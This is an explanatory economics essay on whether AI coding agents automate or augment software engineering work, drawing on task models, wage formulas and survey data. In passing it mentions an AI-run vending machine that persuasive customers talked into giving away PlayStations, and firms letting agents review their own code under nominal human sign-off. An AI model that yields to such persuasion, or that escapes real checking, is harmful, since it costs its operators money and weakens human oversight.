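# Why software engineering is hard to classify as automated or augmented by AI

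## What automation and augmentation mean, and what software engineers do

Economists usually sort the effects of a technology on work into automation and augmentation. Automation means that a machine does a task that a worker used to do. Augmentation means that a tool makes a worker more productive or capable, but the worker still does the work. In public debate about artificial intelligence, automation tends to stand for lost jobs and augmentation for better ones. Software engineering, the work of designing, building and maintaining computer programs, is hard to place in either category. Coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many actions after one request, now produce a large part of the code that professionals deliver, but the people who use them still have plenty of work to do.

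### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Both definitions rest on the task model of production, which economists have developed since the late 1990s. In this model, making any good or service requires completing a set of tasks, and each task goes to the worker or machine that can do it most cheaply. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, a handbook chapter on the approach, give the example of a smartphone. Someone or something has to design it, make the chip and battery, assemble the parts, check the quality and get the phone to a shop. Craft workers, low-skilled workers, people using computerised equipment or robots could do the assembly. A new technology matters because it changes who or what does each task.

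On this view, a job is a bundle of tasks. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that a radiologist reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians and manages staff, and that a plumber estimates costs and orders supplies as well as fixing pipes. A machine that reads X-rays therefore takes over only part of the radiologist's job. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call the task a "notional concept" that can be defined broadly or narrowly. Writing a program, for example, could be a single task or a sequence of steps, where a step is the smallest piece of work in the sequence.

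Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use the electrician's trade to illustrate the main effects a technology can have. An electric cable stripper is a case of augmentation: the electrician still strips the cable, only faster. A robot that installs cabling on commercial building sites by itself is a case of automation. It does what electricians did, and knowing how to install cable loses much of its market value. Ethernet networks, fibre optics and lighting that responds to whether a room is occupied had a different effect again, because they created new tasks: work that did not exist before the technology and that calls for human expertise, meaning know-how that a task requires and that is scarce enough to earn a wage premium. Modern buildings needed more cabling of more complicated kinds, and electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain it. (The full scheme has five categories, and its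 authors concede that most real technologies mix several.)

New tasks account for much of employment. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)* (Autor, 2026) lists wind turbine technician and sommelier among the titles that the US Census added to its index in 2010.

Authors define automation and augmentation differently, and Autor has used two definitions. In his lectures, a technology augments an occupation when it complements what the occupation produces, which raises demand for new and more specialised work, and automates it when it replaces the labour that goes into it. On this definition, new tasks are a sign of augmentation. In the paper on electricians, new tasks are a separate category, and the cable stripper augments electricians' work without creating any. Autor and several co-authors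 also matched patents to occupations and found that, since 1940, augmenting and automating inventions have often applied to the same occupations, so a single label for such an occupation would leave out one or the other.

### Purpose, interaction and effect

The terms "automation" and "augmentation" also cause confusion because people use them to describe different things. People call a tool augmenting because its maker built it to help workers. They call a single interaction augmenting because the person worked through a problem with the tool instead of handing the problem over, and AI companies classify recorded sessions this way. They call a technology augmenting because the wages or employment of its users rose. It can be reasonable to classify purpose, interaction or labour-market effect, but the classification of one does not determine that of the others.

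The task model itself gives a reason for caution about the last of them. In a version by Acemoglu and Restrepo that Autor teaches, the change in a group of workers' real wage is:

wage change = (1/λ) × Y + ((λ − 1)/λ) × A − (1/λ) × M

Y is the growth of total output, A is the group's gain in productivity at the tasks it keeps, and M is the share of its tasks that machines take over, all in per cent. The Greek letter λ measures how readily production shifts towards tasks that have become cheaper. The formula leaves out the knock-on effects when displaced workers compete for other people's tasks. Suppose a tool makes a group 10% more productive at its existing tasks and automates nothing. If λ is 2, the tool directly raises the wage by 5%. If λ is 0.5, it directly lowers the wage by 10%, and pay rises only if total output grows by more than 5%, which a tool for a single occupation is unlikely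 to bring about. Because augmentation alone can cut wages, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo object to "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside labour. In the formula, pay can also rise with automation if output grows enough.

The three classifications give different results for taxi drivers. A navigation app's purpose is to help the driver. On any one trip, though, the app works out the route, a task the driver used to do. Its effect has been to devalue drivers' specialised knowledge of streets and routes, which was once worth a great deal, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) account of Autor's argument. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, puts London's black cab drivers, who have to memorise the city's streets to earn a licence, under the heading "stranded expertise".

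*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that the number of taxi drivers in the United States rose by 209% between 2000 and 2018, while their wages fell by 5% relative to other workers' wages. These are trends, and ride-hailing companies such as Uber grew in the same years, so navigation software cannot account for all of the change. Even so, someone who looked only at employment would classify the software as augmentation, but a driver with twenty years' experience who looked at pay would not.

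### The work of a software engineer

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes software developers as people who analyse users' needs and then design, test and develop software to meet them. Virginia Tech's *Software Developer* also lists planning how the pieces of a system will work together and making sure that a program keeps working. Roughly in order, engineers decide what to build, design it, write the code, test it, have a colleague review it before it joins the shared code, release it to users, and maintain it, sometimes for years. Steps can repeat, because a failed test sends the engineer back to the code and a reviewer's objection can reopen the design.

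Software engineers spend less of their time writing code than outsiders tend to assume. DX's *The gap between developers' ideal and actual workdays* reports a time-use study that divided the working week into 16 activities. Coding took 11% of the week, slightly less than communication and meetings at 12%. Debugging took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. The developers wanted to spend 20% of their time coding.

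*Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) draws on two classic essays from the 1980s to argue that automating the production of code does not in itself automate software engineering. Fred Brooks held that much of the difficulty of software comes from the conceptual structure of the problem, which better tools do not remove. Peter Naur held that a project's lasting asset is the understanding shared by the people who built it, more than the program text. Alenezi's conclusion follows, given the definition, but it leaves open how much of the remaining work AI can also do. The paper's own survey of the field includes agents that plan changes, run tests and submit the result for review.

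### From autocomplete to agents

Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, divide the history of AI coding tools by who executes the work, not by the quality of the underlying model. The early tools only proposed text. Deep TabNine completed code in 2019, and GitHub Copilot, previewed in June 2021, suggested whole lines or functions as the developer typed. From November 2022, developers could describe a problem to ChatGPT in conversation and get back a snippet or an explanation. They still had to read the code, adapt it, put it in the right place and run it, because none of these tools could open a second file, run a test or read an error message unprompted. Agents edit files across a whole project, run commands, read the errors and try again, while the developer specifies what she wants and verifies the result. The first widely used agents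 appeared in March 2024, and agents reached the mass market between November 2024 and May 2025 through products such as Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Models also improved quickly on SWE-bench, a test that gives a model a real reported fault and the code of the project it came from. The best model resolved just under 2% of cases in late 2023, and by May 2025 the figure was above 70% on a human-checked version of the test.

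Developers now vary a good deal in how much of their code they leave to AI agents. The software company JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 where their previous month's code had come from (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). On average, they said agents alone wrote about 47%, they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help, and they wrote 27% unaided. (The shares add up to more than 100% because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of answer brackets.) Only about 22% of developers left more than 80% of their code to agents.

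Some teams have gone much further. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), OpenAI's Brian Yang told a conference that the company built its ChatGPT advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code. He described the engineers as managers of agents. OpenAI sells Codex, so it had reason to pick a project that made Codex look good. In Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a consultant describes an investment fund's in-house system that runs from two to more than a hundred agents at once and lets them exchange messages.

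For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) sent professional engineers two questionnaires six months apart. 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code, and the focus of their work had shifted from creating software towards verifying it.

### The export button

A small and imaginary case makes the difficulty easier to see. A firm has a web page on which customers look at their bills, and customers have asked for a button that downloads their invoices as a spreadsheet. Three employees have something to do with it. The senior engineer built much of the billing system. The junior engineer is in a first job. The billing analyst knows the invoices thoroughly and does not program. Without an agent, the work might go like this:

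| Step | For the export button | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to build | Which columns and dates to include; whether refunds appear | Billing analyst and senior engineer |
| Design | Make the file at once, or in the background for large accounts | Senior engineer |
| Write code | The button, and the program that gathers the invoices | Junior engineer |
| Test | Totals match the page; a month with no invoices causes no error | Junior engineer |
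| Review | Among other things, no customer can download another's invoices | Senior engineer |
| Release | Put the button on the live page | Senior engineer |
| Maintain | Change the export when tax rules or invoice formats change | Junior engineer, with help |

Now the firm buys a coding agent that can write the code and the tests, and any of the three can send it the request. The senior engineer might send it and go straight from design to review, leaving the junior engineer nothing to write. The junior engineer might send it and spend the time reading code and asking why it works. Or the billing analyst might describe the button in plain language and pass the result to the senior engineer for review.

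The analyst's route is more plausible than it was a few years ago. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached a verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. An AI model made these judgements from transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

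The firm's agent does much the same work whoever sends the request. Its maker may well advertise it as an assistant for engineers, but a log of the session would record one person handing all the coding to it. Any effects on the three employees' pay and the firm's next round of hiring would appear only later, in other records. Does the agent automate or augment work, and for which of the three employees?

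## The case that the distinction is real and should guide policy

Economists who defend the distinction think it matters because workers' pay and bargaining power depend on it. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, businesses and governments have put too much emphasis on making machines imitate people. The title refers to a test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson uses "automation" for machines that copy what workers already do, which lets employers replace them, and "augmentation" for machines that let people do things they never could before, which makes employers need them more.

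### Why replaceable workers lose power

Much of the argument concerns who owns knowledge. Economists who study contracts have found that people who control something a business cannot do without have strong bargaining power. For most of history, useful knowledge was in people's heads, where nobody else could own it, and no one person knew enough to run even a medium-sized business. Firms therefore had to share income and decisions with the people who knew how things worked. But knowledge inside a machine belongs to whoever owns the machine. Brynjolfsson accepts that a highly automated society could still share the proceeds, but he worries that people who no longer produced anything the owners needed could not stop the owners from changing the terms later. The "trap" is that people without power cannot improve their position.

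Software engineers' knowledge of their programs can give them bargaining power. If Naur was right that a project's lasting asset is the understanding shared by the people who built it, the project loses that asset when they leave. Coding agents could weaken the engineers' position without putting anyone out of work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes about nine-tenths of the code for Claude Code, and that the product's team says nobody has a full mental model of the program. Large programs outgrew any one person's memory long before AI, but if a whole team understands less of its own program than it used to, its members have less bargaining power, on Brynjolfsson's reasoning.

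Brynjolfsson also thinks that copying human work creates less value than extending it. He imagines the mythical inventor Daedalus automating every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had a lot of leisure, but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value economies have created since came from goods and services that did not exist then.

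Researchers and firms both have reasons to automate too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know in advance that those abilities are possible. Managers can swap a machine into one task and measure the saving without redesigning the business. American tax law also favours machines. In 2021 the top federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a business without employees pays no payroll tax. Firms also don't bear all the losses to families and towns when jobs disappear.

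Acemoglu and colleagues, whose paper on pro-worker AI is the source of the electrician example, agree that the market leans towards automation and add that shareholders can gain from it at workers' expense. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because a profitable product depends on what they know. If managers make those workers replaceable, shareholders can keep the difference, so the change may be profitable even when it lowers the firm's total output. Well-paid software engineers would be an obvious target. However, the evidence that investment is going in the wrong direction is thin. No authoritative estimates exist, and the three economists rely on anecdotes and what they call an informal assessment. Acemoglu was firmer at the paper's launch, where he said of new tasks that "this is not the direction that AI is going", according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI +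 work* (2026).

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Brynjolfsson's essay has almost no mathematics. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, provide some, starting from an identity:

wage bill = value added × labour share

The wage bill, which is everything employers pay for labour, equals value added multiplied by the labour share. Value added is the value of an industry's output minus what the industry bought from others, and the labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers. Automation changes both. It makes production cheaper, which raises value added and increases demand for labour in tasks that have not been automated (the productivity effect). It also takes tasks away from workers, which lowers the labour share (the displacement effect).

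In the simplest version of the model, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60% of the tasks in an industry with a value added of $100 million, and so receive $60 million. If machines then reduce people's share of tasks to 50%, value added must grow to $120 million to keep the wage bill at $60 million. A machine that is far cheaper or better than the workers it replaces might raise value added that much. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but save little, and so can harm wages more than much better machines would.

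New tasks have the opposite effect on the labour share. When a technology creates work in which people have the advantage over machines, it brings labour back into production. This reinstatement effect, as Acemoglu and Restrepo call it, raises both value added and the labour share, so it always raises demand for labour. Their examples of tasks that computers created include software and app development, database design and computer security, so software engineering is itself a product of reinstatement.

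*What makes new work different from more work?*, a paper by Autor and three co-authors from the MIT Stone Center, suggests that governments can encourage the creation of new work. The factories that the United States built during the Second World War seem to have moved local workers into better-paid and more expert work. The paper attributes the higher pay in new work to the scarcity of the expertise it requires.

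Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their model to American industries. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%, which reduced labour demand by about 10% over the period. Growth in the wage bill per head slowed from 2.5% to 1.33% a year, though more because of weaker productivity growth than because of the shift in tasks.

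These figures are indirect, because nobody observed tasks moving between workers and machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much of the change in each industry's labour share could be explained by the prices of labour and capital, then attributed unexplained falls to automation and unexplained rises to new tasks. The method assumes that an industry either automates tasks or creates new ones at any given time. The paper acknowledges that if an industry does both within five years, the method underestimates both. Software now seems to be doing both, so the method would show only the net effect there.

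### Five kinds of technology

In 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues sorted technologies into five categories. Three are familiar from the electrician's trade, where the cable stripper is labour-augmenting, the cabling robot is automating, and Ethernet created new tasks. A fourth, capital-augmenting technology, improves a machine that already does a task, as when a lighter and faster cable stripper replaces an older model. The fifth, expertise-levelling technology, lets less expert workers do what used to require someone else's training. For example, a medical technician can use a pulse oximeter to read a patient's blood oxygen level quickly. Previously, one person had to draw the blood, another had to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result.

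| Category | Wages of the workers affected | Value of their expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Up or down | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting | Up or down | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
| Automating | Often down for those who lose tasks; others may gain | Down | Down |
| New task-creating | Up | Up | Up |
| Expertise-levelling | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down |

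The first row is consistent with the wage formula: a tool that only speeds workers up can lower their pay, because the price of their work may fall by more than their output rises. This is compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier paper, which concludes that such tools raise demand for labour under plausible assumptions. That result is for labour as a whole, which can gain even when the workers whose output has become cheaper lose.

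In this scheme, only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, so calling a tool "augmenting" is not enough to recommend it. Brynjolfsson uses "augmentation" for machines that enable people to do what they never could before, which is closer to new task creation than to the cable stripper. Defenders of the distinction are therefore mostly separating automation from new tasks, and faster versions of old work fall somewhere in between.

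Brynjolfsson also concedes that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation, and that the outcome depends heavily on how people use them. He doubts that any official could define in advance which inventions augment workers, so he prefers broad incentives, such as taxing wages and capital income more equally, to rules about particular technologies. He compares these incentives to a carbon tax, which encourages cleaner energy without picking the method. Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals, several of them aimed more directly at the kind of AI that firms build.

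### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

To show that the choice is real, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an airline buying AI for its maintenance hangars. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and federal certification. The airline wants their work to be reliable and cheap, and each of three imaginary tools would help.

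The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors mounted on a hard hat to guide an untrained worker through an inspection or repair. Its makers boast that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the job, and they hope eventually to replace the worker with a robot. Even if an airline hired more technicians, their pay would fall because the job would no longer require their expertise.

The AMT Assistant is for trained technicians. They upload photographs, diagnostic data and notes, and it suggests tests and procedures, fills in the regulatory paperwork and provides practice cases. Technicians can take on harder repairs and learn faster. But novices gain most and may newly compete with experienced technicians, so the tool is partly expertise-levelling.

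AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft and supports them on the job. Since hardly anyone does that work yet, the technicians who move into it don't take jobs from other workers. Acemoglu and colleagues count only Liftoff as unequivocally pro-worker, and acknowledge that it may be a rare case.

The firm that wanted an export button would have trouble placing its coding agent on this list. When the billing analyst describes the button and gets working code, the agent is much like the Automator, because the analyst needs no training in programming. When a senior engineer uses the same agent to investigate a difficult fault, it is more like the Assistant. The designers of the hangar tools decided what kind of tool each would be, but what kind of tool the coding agent is depends on who uses it and for what.

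Acemoglu and colleagues run into the same difficulty with two real tools. Empowerment Companion gives cleaners guidance on each job and checks the result with computer vision. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The economists guess that the tools differ little in technology, and attribute the difference to intention. Empowerment Companion is meant to build workers' autonomy, while Flex appears to be meant for central control. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' tool the way Amazon uses Flex. The distinction still holds, but it applies to employers' decisions as much as to products.

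Autor and Thompson mention one candidate for new work in software engineering, the "forward deployed engineer", who adapts a supplier's software to a customer's business on site. American statistical agencies did not recognise the title before 2025. Supervising a hundred AI agents at once might be another candidate. Either would fully count as new work only if the skill stayed scarce enough to earn a wage premium, and it is too early to know whether it will.

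### Expert and inexpert tasks

Automation only sometimes lowers the value of what workers know, and Autor and Thompson try to explain when it does. They compare two clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost simple work such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the problem-solving. Their real wages rose 39% and their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost the work that took training, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13% while their employment grew 175%.

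In Autor and Thompson's 2025 model, each worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines do not do, so the hardest of these tasks determines who can enter the occupation. If a machine takes over the hardest task, more people qualify, and the newcomers hold down pay. Pay rises if a machine takes over the easy tasks, because the remaining workers spend more time on work that few people can do. The same task may also count as expert work in one occupation but not in another. Proofreading, for example, is a routine task for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant.

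They tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They counted a task as requiring more expertise if its description used rare words specific to a field, so that they didn't have to judge each task themselves. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. Losing tasks did not by itself lower wages.

Vocabulary is an imperfect measure of skill, although it predicts pay even among occupations with similar levels of education. The employment result also has another possible explanation, which Autor and Thompson acknowledge. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because software let them produce all the accounts anyone wanted, not because the job became harder to enter. Early evidence on AI provides some support. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a study of job postings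 in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which found that wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the same idea with Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors and editing software but went on strike in 2023, partly to resist AI. Both technologies automate part of their work, but the writers' reactions were consistent because studios pay them for knowing how to construct a story. Word processors left that knowledge as valuable as before, while AI could reduce its value by producing stories cheaply.

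Writing code can resemble either case. If the senior engineer has already decided that the export will run in the background, which records it will include and how it will check a customer's identity, turning those decisions into code is close to typing up a scene. If the engineer asks only for "an export button" and accepts what comes back, the agent has made the decisions too, which is much nearer to what the screenwriters feared. The time an engineer spends on code is a poor guide to which case applies, just as a screenwriter may spend most of the day typing without being paid for the typing itself.

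Autor and Thompson apply their framework to software engineering. For senior engineers, they write, AI automates inexpert work such as writing standard code, looking up syntax and routine debugging, so their pay will probably rise as they concentrate on design. For junior engineers, writing code that works is the expert part of the job, so automating it should lower their pay, although more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill may enter the field. Hiring data can show whether this prediction is right. They also recognize that firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere, and expect apprenticeships, residencies or simulators to fill the gap if employers value experienced engineers enough.

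Their example was code-generation tools such as GitHub Copilot, but agents in late 2026 do much more than write standard code and syntax. The expert parts of a senior engineer's job are the same as before, but the tools now do more of the inexpert parts and are closer to being able to do the expert ones. Amazon's warehouses show that one occupation can go through both changes. Software first removed the more expert parts of the work, such as tracking stock, and robots may now remove much of the rest, leaving fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. For senior engineers the order could be reversed, so that they gain while agents take over the routine work and lose if agents become good at design.

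### Is AI too unreliable to work alone?

The policy case depends heavily on whether agents can do what an expert does, because a firm would then have little reason to keep the expert. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI is not trustworthy enough for this, citing an AI-run vending machine that gave away PlayStations to persuasive customers. A tool that replaces people has to be almost flawless, they argue, whereas one that helps people, such as a stethoscope, can be useful even if it makes mistakes. They conclude that in most cases AI will be better at collaboration than at automation, which makes pro-worker AI practical as well as desirable.

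Software is an awkward case for this argument. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves include coding among the roles whose core AI will probably automate. Agents also now work unattended for long periods. InfoQ mentions a proposed change to Claude Code that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions* (Smith, 2026) describes a prototype from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that coordinates several agents and can start fixing a fault without a direct request.

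Automating software work does not require flawless models, because an agent can run the program, see that a test fails and try again before any customer is affected. The process can be fairly dependable even if the individual attempts are not. Models therefore don't need to be as reliable on each attempt to replace a person in coding as they would in surgery, which weakens the argument that AI is too unreliable to replace programmers.

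The distinction still matters where tests miss a fault. An export button that lets one customer download another's invoices may pass every test the agent wrote for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions from open-source developers. Only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved changes. Changes made by "vibe coding", in which the user tells the agent what to do and does not review the result, introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of human work. Narayanan and Kapoor caution that these figures may not hold elsewhere, because the developers volunteered to have their work logged.

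Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, argues that further gains in reliability are harder than they look. Going from 90% reliability to 99% means making a tenth as many errors, and in the experience of people who build safety-critical software, it takes about as much effort as getting to 90% did. If an agent submits a hundred changes and ten contain a serious fault, a reviewer who does not know which ten has to read them all. If only one is faulty, the reviewer still has to read them all to be sure of finding it, unless the firm is willing to accept the fault. A firm probably would accept it in a one-off internal report, but probably not in its billing system. Whether a firm keeps an expert reviewer therefore depends as much on how much harm a mistake would do as on how reliable the agent is.

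Many firms have not waited for AI to become highly reliable. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the finding that 45% consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Even so, the results do not suggest that unreliability by itself leads firms to collaborate with AI, since some delegate the work anyway and accept the risk.

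The argument may also hold only for a short time. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess and Go, teams of a person and a machine could for a while beat either alone, until the machines improved and the person had nothing to add. They think a key question for any occupation is whether collaboration will last or give way to full automation. Coding agents have improved quickly enough to make that a serious question for engineers.

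Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason for keeping people involved that does not depend on AI making mistakes. They expect software teams to remain accountable for what they deliver, and they argue that where technical barriers fall, societies can choose to keep people accountable through law, policy and shared norms. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. On this view, collaboration would depend partly on policy, which gives policymakers a better reason to care about the distinction than a forecast that AI will keep making errors.

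Such rules would have to ensure that the person's judgement affected the outcome. The consultancy Thoughtworks uses the term *human-in-the-loop theater* for arrangements in which a person approves an agent's actions without really checking them. An engineer in that position would still have a job and be recorded as the agent's supervisor, but the firm would have little reason to pay for the engineer's expertise.

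## The case that automating one task augments the same worker's other tasks

When a coding agent takes over writing code, it frees up part of the engineer's working week. Some economists argue that how the engineer uses this time matters as much as the automation itself. If the engineer spends it on design and review, and does both better as a result, the agent has automated one task and augmented the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%.

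### Tasks whose qualities multiply

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this argument in *O-Ring Automation*. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal, for work in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. The qualities of the tasks in such work multiply instead of adding up, so a well-designed and thoroughly tested billing page is close to worthless if the step that checks a customer's identity fails.

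In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, Imas and Shukla model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, where the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, and the worker then spends no time on that task.

Suppose an engineer has one unit of time and four tasks: design, writing code, writing tests and review. Each task gets a quarter of the time and so has a quality of 0.25. Output is the product of the four qualities, 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0039. (The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.) Now machines write the code and the tests, also at a quality of 0.25. The engineer can give half a unit of time to design and half to review, so output is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0156. That is four times as much, and all of the gain comes from better design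 and review, since the machines are no better at their two tasks than the engineer was.

| Tasks done by machines | Engineer's quality on each remaining task | Output | Output, with the start as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0039 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.0093 | 237 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0156 | 400 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.0156 | 400 |
| 4 | none left | 0.0039 | 100 |

Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. They conclude that labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and that exposure indices, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. One widely cited index, from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and three co-authors, counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. By that measure, about 19%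 of American workers could see half or more of their tasks affected. Imas and Shukla complain that people who read that a job is 80% exposed imagine that 80% of it will disappear. In the example, output quadruples even though the engineer loses half of the tasks.

Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, writes that at the level of an occupation the focus mechanism "can look like augmentation", even though it starts when a machine takes over a task. An economist who counted the engineer's tasks would correctly find two automated, and one who measured the same engineer's output would correctly find a large gain in productivity.

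### When the gain disappears

The machines have to be good enough. In general, with *n* tasks, *k* of them done by machines of quality θ, output is:

output = θ^k × (1/(n − k))^(n − k)

With two of the four tasks automated, output stays at its old level when the machine's quality, θ, is 0.125, half of what the engineer used to achieve on each task. A machine can therefore be noticeably worse than the engineer at the tasks it takes over and still raise output. But at a quality of 0.1, output falls to 0.0025, about a third less than the engineer produced alone, because the extra attention to design and review no longer makes up for bad code and bad tests.

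The gain to the worker may also end once machines can do the last task well. With machines of quality 0.25, handing over the engineer's final task would cut output by three-quarters, so the firm has a strong reason to keep the engineer. With machines of quality 0.9, three machines and the engineer produce 0.73, while four machines alone produce 0.66. The engineer then adds only a tenth of the output, and a firm that pays more than that tenth is worth would save money by letting the engineer go, ignoring the rent on the fourth machine. Gans argues that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because a worker can become more valuable while the firm's alternatives improve. Before coding agents, Growiec (2021) found in *Automation, Partial and Full* that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the others, while automating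 all of them lowers it.

Imas and Shukla add that firms try harder to automate a job's last task than its earlier ones. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm spends the money and still has to employ the worker. If no others do, it saves the whole wage. They therefore worry more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight. One reader commented under their post that workers in jobs with many tasks might become more and more valuable, then suddenly stop being valuable. Software engineers are closer to the consultants, since the time-use study that DX reported split their week into 16 activities.

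Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. In the table, the first machine raises output from 100 to 237 and the second raises it from 237 to 400, so the second adds more. If each machine costs the equivalent of 140 units of output, the first isn't worth buying alone, but the two together cost 280 and add 300. A firm might therefore reject a coding agent one year and automate both coding and testing the next, after only a small improvement in the agent.

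For engineers, the model's weakest assumption is that freed time goes to the tasks that limit quality. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to save time on documentation, support tickets and routine debugging, and spends that time refining a tool that is enjoyable to work on. Payroll records would show almost no change. Extra time also doesn't improve every task. An extra hour of review may catch a serious fault, but an extra hour of meetings probably won't. A typical engineer would also gain only a modest amount of time. Coding and debugging took 20% of the week in the DX study, so even if agents did all of both, the time for everything else would grow by only a quarter. Depending on demand for software, the firm may instead have fewer engineers do the same work.

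Besides letting workers focus, AI could change which tasks they can do with the skills they already have. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents several models in which AI automates nothing, including one with this effect. In that model, overall productivity depends heavily on tasks that few people do, because these become bottlenecks that limit total output however fast the other tasks become. Reviewing code could become such a bottleneck in a firm with many agents and few senior engineers.

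### Steps that share a check

Gans and Goldfarb's tasks come in no particular order, but software does get made in a rough order, and that affects what a firm should give to AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, each done in one of three ways:

- A *manual* step is one a person does without AI.
- An *augmented* step is one the AI does and a person then checks.
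- An *automated* step is one the AI does without any check, because its output goes straight into the next AI step.

An AI chain is a run of consecutive steps done by AI, of which a person checks only the last. The last step is augmented, and any steps before it are automated. A single AI step that a person checks is a chain of length one, so AI can work unsupervised only within a longer chain.

"Augmented" is used here in an unusual sense, for steps where the AI does the work and the person writes the request and checks the answer. The electrician with an electric cable stripper, by contrast, still strips the cable. By the usual definition of automation, the AI has automated the step and given the worker a new task of checking.

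The cost of a chain, in a worker's time, is:

expected time = time for one check of the last step ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × …)

The worker sends the request, checks the result and tries again if it is wrong. Dividing by the success rate accounts for the repeats, since a request that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. The time for one check includes writing the request.

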